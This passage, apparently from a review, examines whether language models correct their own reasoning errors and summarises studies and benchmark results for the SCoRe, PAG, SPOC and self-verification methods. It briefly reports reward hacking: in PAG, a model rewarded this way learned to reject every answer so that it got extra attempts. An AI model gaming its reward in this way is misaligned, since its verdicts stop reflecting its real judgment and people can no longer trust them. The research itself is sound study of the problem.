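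*REIN* (2026) reports that a model trained specifically for reflection fixed only 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) but spoiled only 22 of 2,454 correct ones (0.9%), a net gain of about 1.9 percentage points. The model could also decline to answer, and it did so mostly when its draft was wrong or unreliable.

All these counts miss corrections that a model makes before it states any answer. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) puts such reflection in a separate category. If a model notices a slip in its third step and fixes it, the method used by Kang and colleagues credits the fix to the first answer. Some evidence suggests that models can find errors at this stage. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) planted one mistake in arithmetic and equation-solving steps and asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to find the earliest wrong step.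 The model sometimes chose exactly the right one, but finding a mistake on request is easier than noticing one unprompted.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in a chain of thought. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, and had GPT-4o look for such changes in more than a million solutions. About 6% contained one. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, solutions that changed strategy were correct 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the others.

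Much of that gap comes from the mix of tasks. By the published counts, about 83% of the changes occurred on Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, and the gap shrank to about 8 points in comparisons of attempts at the same problem. These results show that a visible change of strategy is a poor sign that the answer is correct, but they don't show that changing strategy does harm, since a model may change strategy because its attempt is already going badly.

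But when the researchers forced the same model to reconsider, by running it again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider", its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Judging by their counts, the second pass corrected about 23% of the wrong answers and changed about 23% of the correct answers to wrong ones. As with DeepSeek V3.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy rose because the model had started with more wrong answers than correct ones.

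### Why training on reflection can still help

Kang and colleagues investigated why models learn so much from long chains of thought full of reflections if those reflections correct so little. They took correct solutions by Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 that stated the correct answer more than six times, and made six versions of the training data by cutting the solutions off after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth answer. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version, keeping the total amount of text equal.

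| Source of the solutions | Gain from training on six answers instead of one (points) | Part from better first answers | Part from reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 | 3.75 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8 | 2.65 | 1.15 |

Most of the gain came from better first answers. The six-answer version covered only about half as many problems as the one-answer version, so a larger variety of problems cannot explain the improvement. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checking exposes the model to several ways of solving the same problem.

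Training on examples of successful correction did not teach the models to correct themselves. The researchers varied the share of training solutions in which a wrong answer became correct from none to all, but the chance that a trained model followed a wrong answer with a correct one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%. Reinforcement learning also did little to improve reflection in two MiroMind models. It improved the first answers of the 7-billion-parameter model by 7.7 points and those of the 32-billion-parameter model by 4.6, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

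The best argument for learned reflection is that it can improve the generator even when visible corrections are rare. Wu and Raghunathan similarly found that practice at revising made first answers better. Removing reflections from the training data because they rarely change an answer could therefore weaken the model.

### Three methods that train self-correction

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced SCoRe, an early method that produced a clear gain without outside feedback at test time. The model always writes a second attempt and never gives a separate verdict. When the researchers simply rewarded correct answers, the model learned to write the best first answer it could and then leave it alone. SCoRe avoids this in two stages:

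1. It rewards only the second attempt, with a penalty that keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would write.
2. It rewards both attempts and adds a bonus when a wrong answer becomes correct. If a correct answer becomes wrong, the bonus turns into an equal penalty.

*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer, give an explicit verdict on its answer, and revise only if it judges the answer wrong. The training rewards correct answers and accurate verdicts separately. When the researchers also counted the revised answer's reward towards the verdict, the model learned to reject every answer, because each rejection gave it another attempt.

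Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) came closer to the way a reasoning model works with SPOC, the method in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*. The model alternates between solutions and verdicts in a single output until it accepts a solution. They first fine-tuned the model on two kinds of examples: its own wrong solutions, each followed by a short explanation of the error and a correct solution, and correct solutions, each followed by an acceptance. They then used reinforcement learning to reward every correct solution and every accurate verdict.

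The table shows results on MATH-500 before and after training. The untrained models in the SPOC rows gave only one answer.

| Method and model | Verdict accuracy (%) | First answer correct (%) | Final answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe, Gemini 1.5 Flash | No verdict | 52.6 → 60.0 | 41.4 → 64.4 |
| PAG, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.3 → 81.7 | 53.2 → 62.2 | 52.4 → 65.2 |
| PAG, Qwen2.5-7B | 47.5 → 90.7 | 76.0 → 80.3 | 76.1 → 82.3 |
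| SPOC, Llama-3.1-8B | Not reported → 80.2 | 52.2 → 59.0 | – → 61.0 |
| SPOC, Llama-3.1-70B | Not reported → 80.0 | 65.8 → 77.0 | – → 77.4 |

SCoRe raised final accuracy by 23 points. Only 1.2 of those points came from correcting more wrong answers, while 7.4 came from better first answers and 14.4 from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. A developer could have avoided those harmful changes by not asking the original model to revise. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers reached 61.8% on the first attempt, 2.6 points below SCoRe's final accuracy.

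On programming, revision mattered more. Gemini 1.0 Pro's first-answer accuracy on HumanEval fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%, but its final accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

PAG's large rise in verdict accuracy needs a similar correction. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B accepted 53% of its correct answers and rejected only 4% of its wrong ones. Accepting every answer would have been more accurate. Rates this low suggest that many verdicts were missing or unreadable, so part of the rise may come from the model learning to state a verdict at all.

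After training, the model rejected 66% of its wrong answers and 9% of its correct ones, yet revision added only 3 points. These figures imply that it corrected only 12% to 34% of the wrong answers it rejected, depending on how many of the correct answers it rejected became wrong.

SPOC's two models had almost the same verdict accuracy, but the smaller one had more trouble correcting wrong answers and the larger one had more trouble detecting them. The 8-billion-parameter model rejected 135 of its 205 wrong first answers, wrote a second solution for 79 of them and corrected 18. The 70-billion-parameter model rejected only 15 of 115, and its verdict accuracy would have been 77% if it had accepted every answer. In a separate count, it wrote second solutions for eight wrong answers and corrected five. These numbers are small, but weaker and stronger models differed in the same way among terminal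 agents.

SPOC was much less useful for a model that could already reason. It raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 62.6% to as much as 87.2% on MATH-500, but the model scored 88.9% without this training when the researchers used its own text encoding and chat settings.

### Separating better verdicts from better first answers

SCoRe's model gives no verdict on its answers, so researchers can't tell whether it became a better judge of them or just more reluctant to change them. PAG and SPOC record the first answer, the verdict and the revision, which lets researchers measure how each one changes. But these records alone aren't enough to attribute a better first answer to verdict training, because the same weights learn both tasks.

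Models trained with PAG and SPOC gave more accurate first answers, before any revision, than models given ordinary training on answers. On MATH-500, PAG's advantage was 0.6 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.7 points with Llama-3-8B. SPOC's advantage was 3.8 points with the smaller Llama-3.1 model and 2.8 with the larger, although SPOC also included an extra round of fine-tuning.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of each model only to give correct answers and another only to judge its own answers. Half of the answers in each batch used to train judging were correct, so always accepting or always rejecting earned no advantage. The researchers then measured answer accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and verdict accuracy on another model's solutions.

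| Model | Answers correct after answer training (%) | Answers correct after verdict training (%) | Verdict accuracy before training (%) | Verdict accuracy after answer training (%) | Verdict accuracy after verdict training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

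Verdict training made the models' answers about as accurate as answer training did, and the 7-billion-parameter model used only a quarter as much text. The models answered without a separate checking step, so the benefit must have come through the generator. Answer training did little to improve the two smaller models' verdicts, but it improved the largest model's verdicts almost as much as verdict training did.

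However, the comparison does not include the models' answer accuracy before training. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues measured the untrained 7-billion-parameter model at 76.0% on MATH-500, higher than either trained copy here (70.9% and 74.7%). Differences in prompts or sampling could explain the gap, but equal results from the two kinds of training may mean that neither helped that model much.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested using the improved verdicts to help choose the model's final answer. After verdict training, the smallest model scored 55.2% on MATH-500 by majority vote and 56.4% when its verdicts also counted towards the choice. With the same number of training steps, alternating between answer training and verdict training raised answer accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points over answer training alone at all three model sizes.
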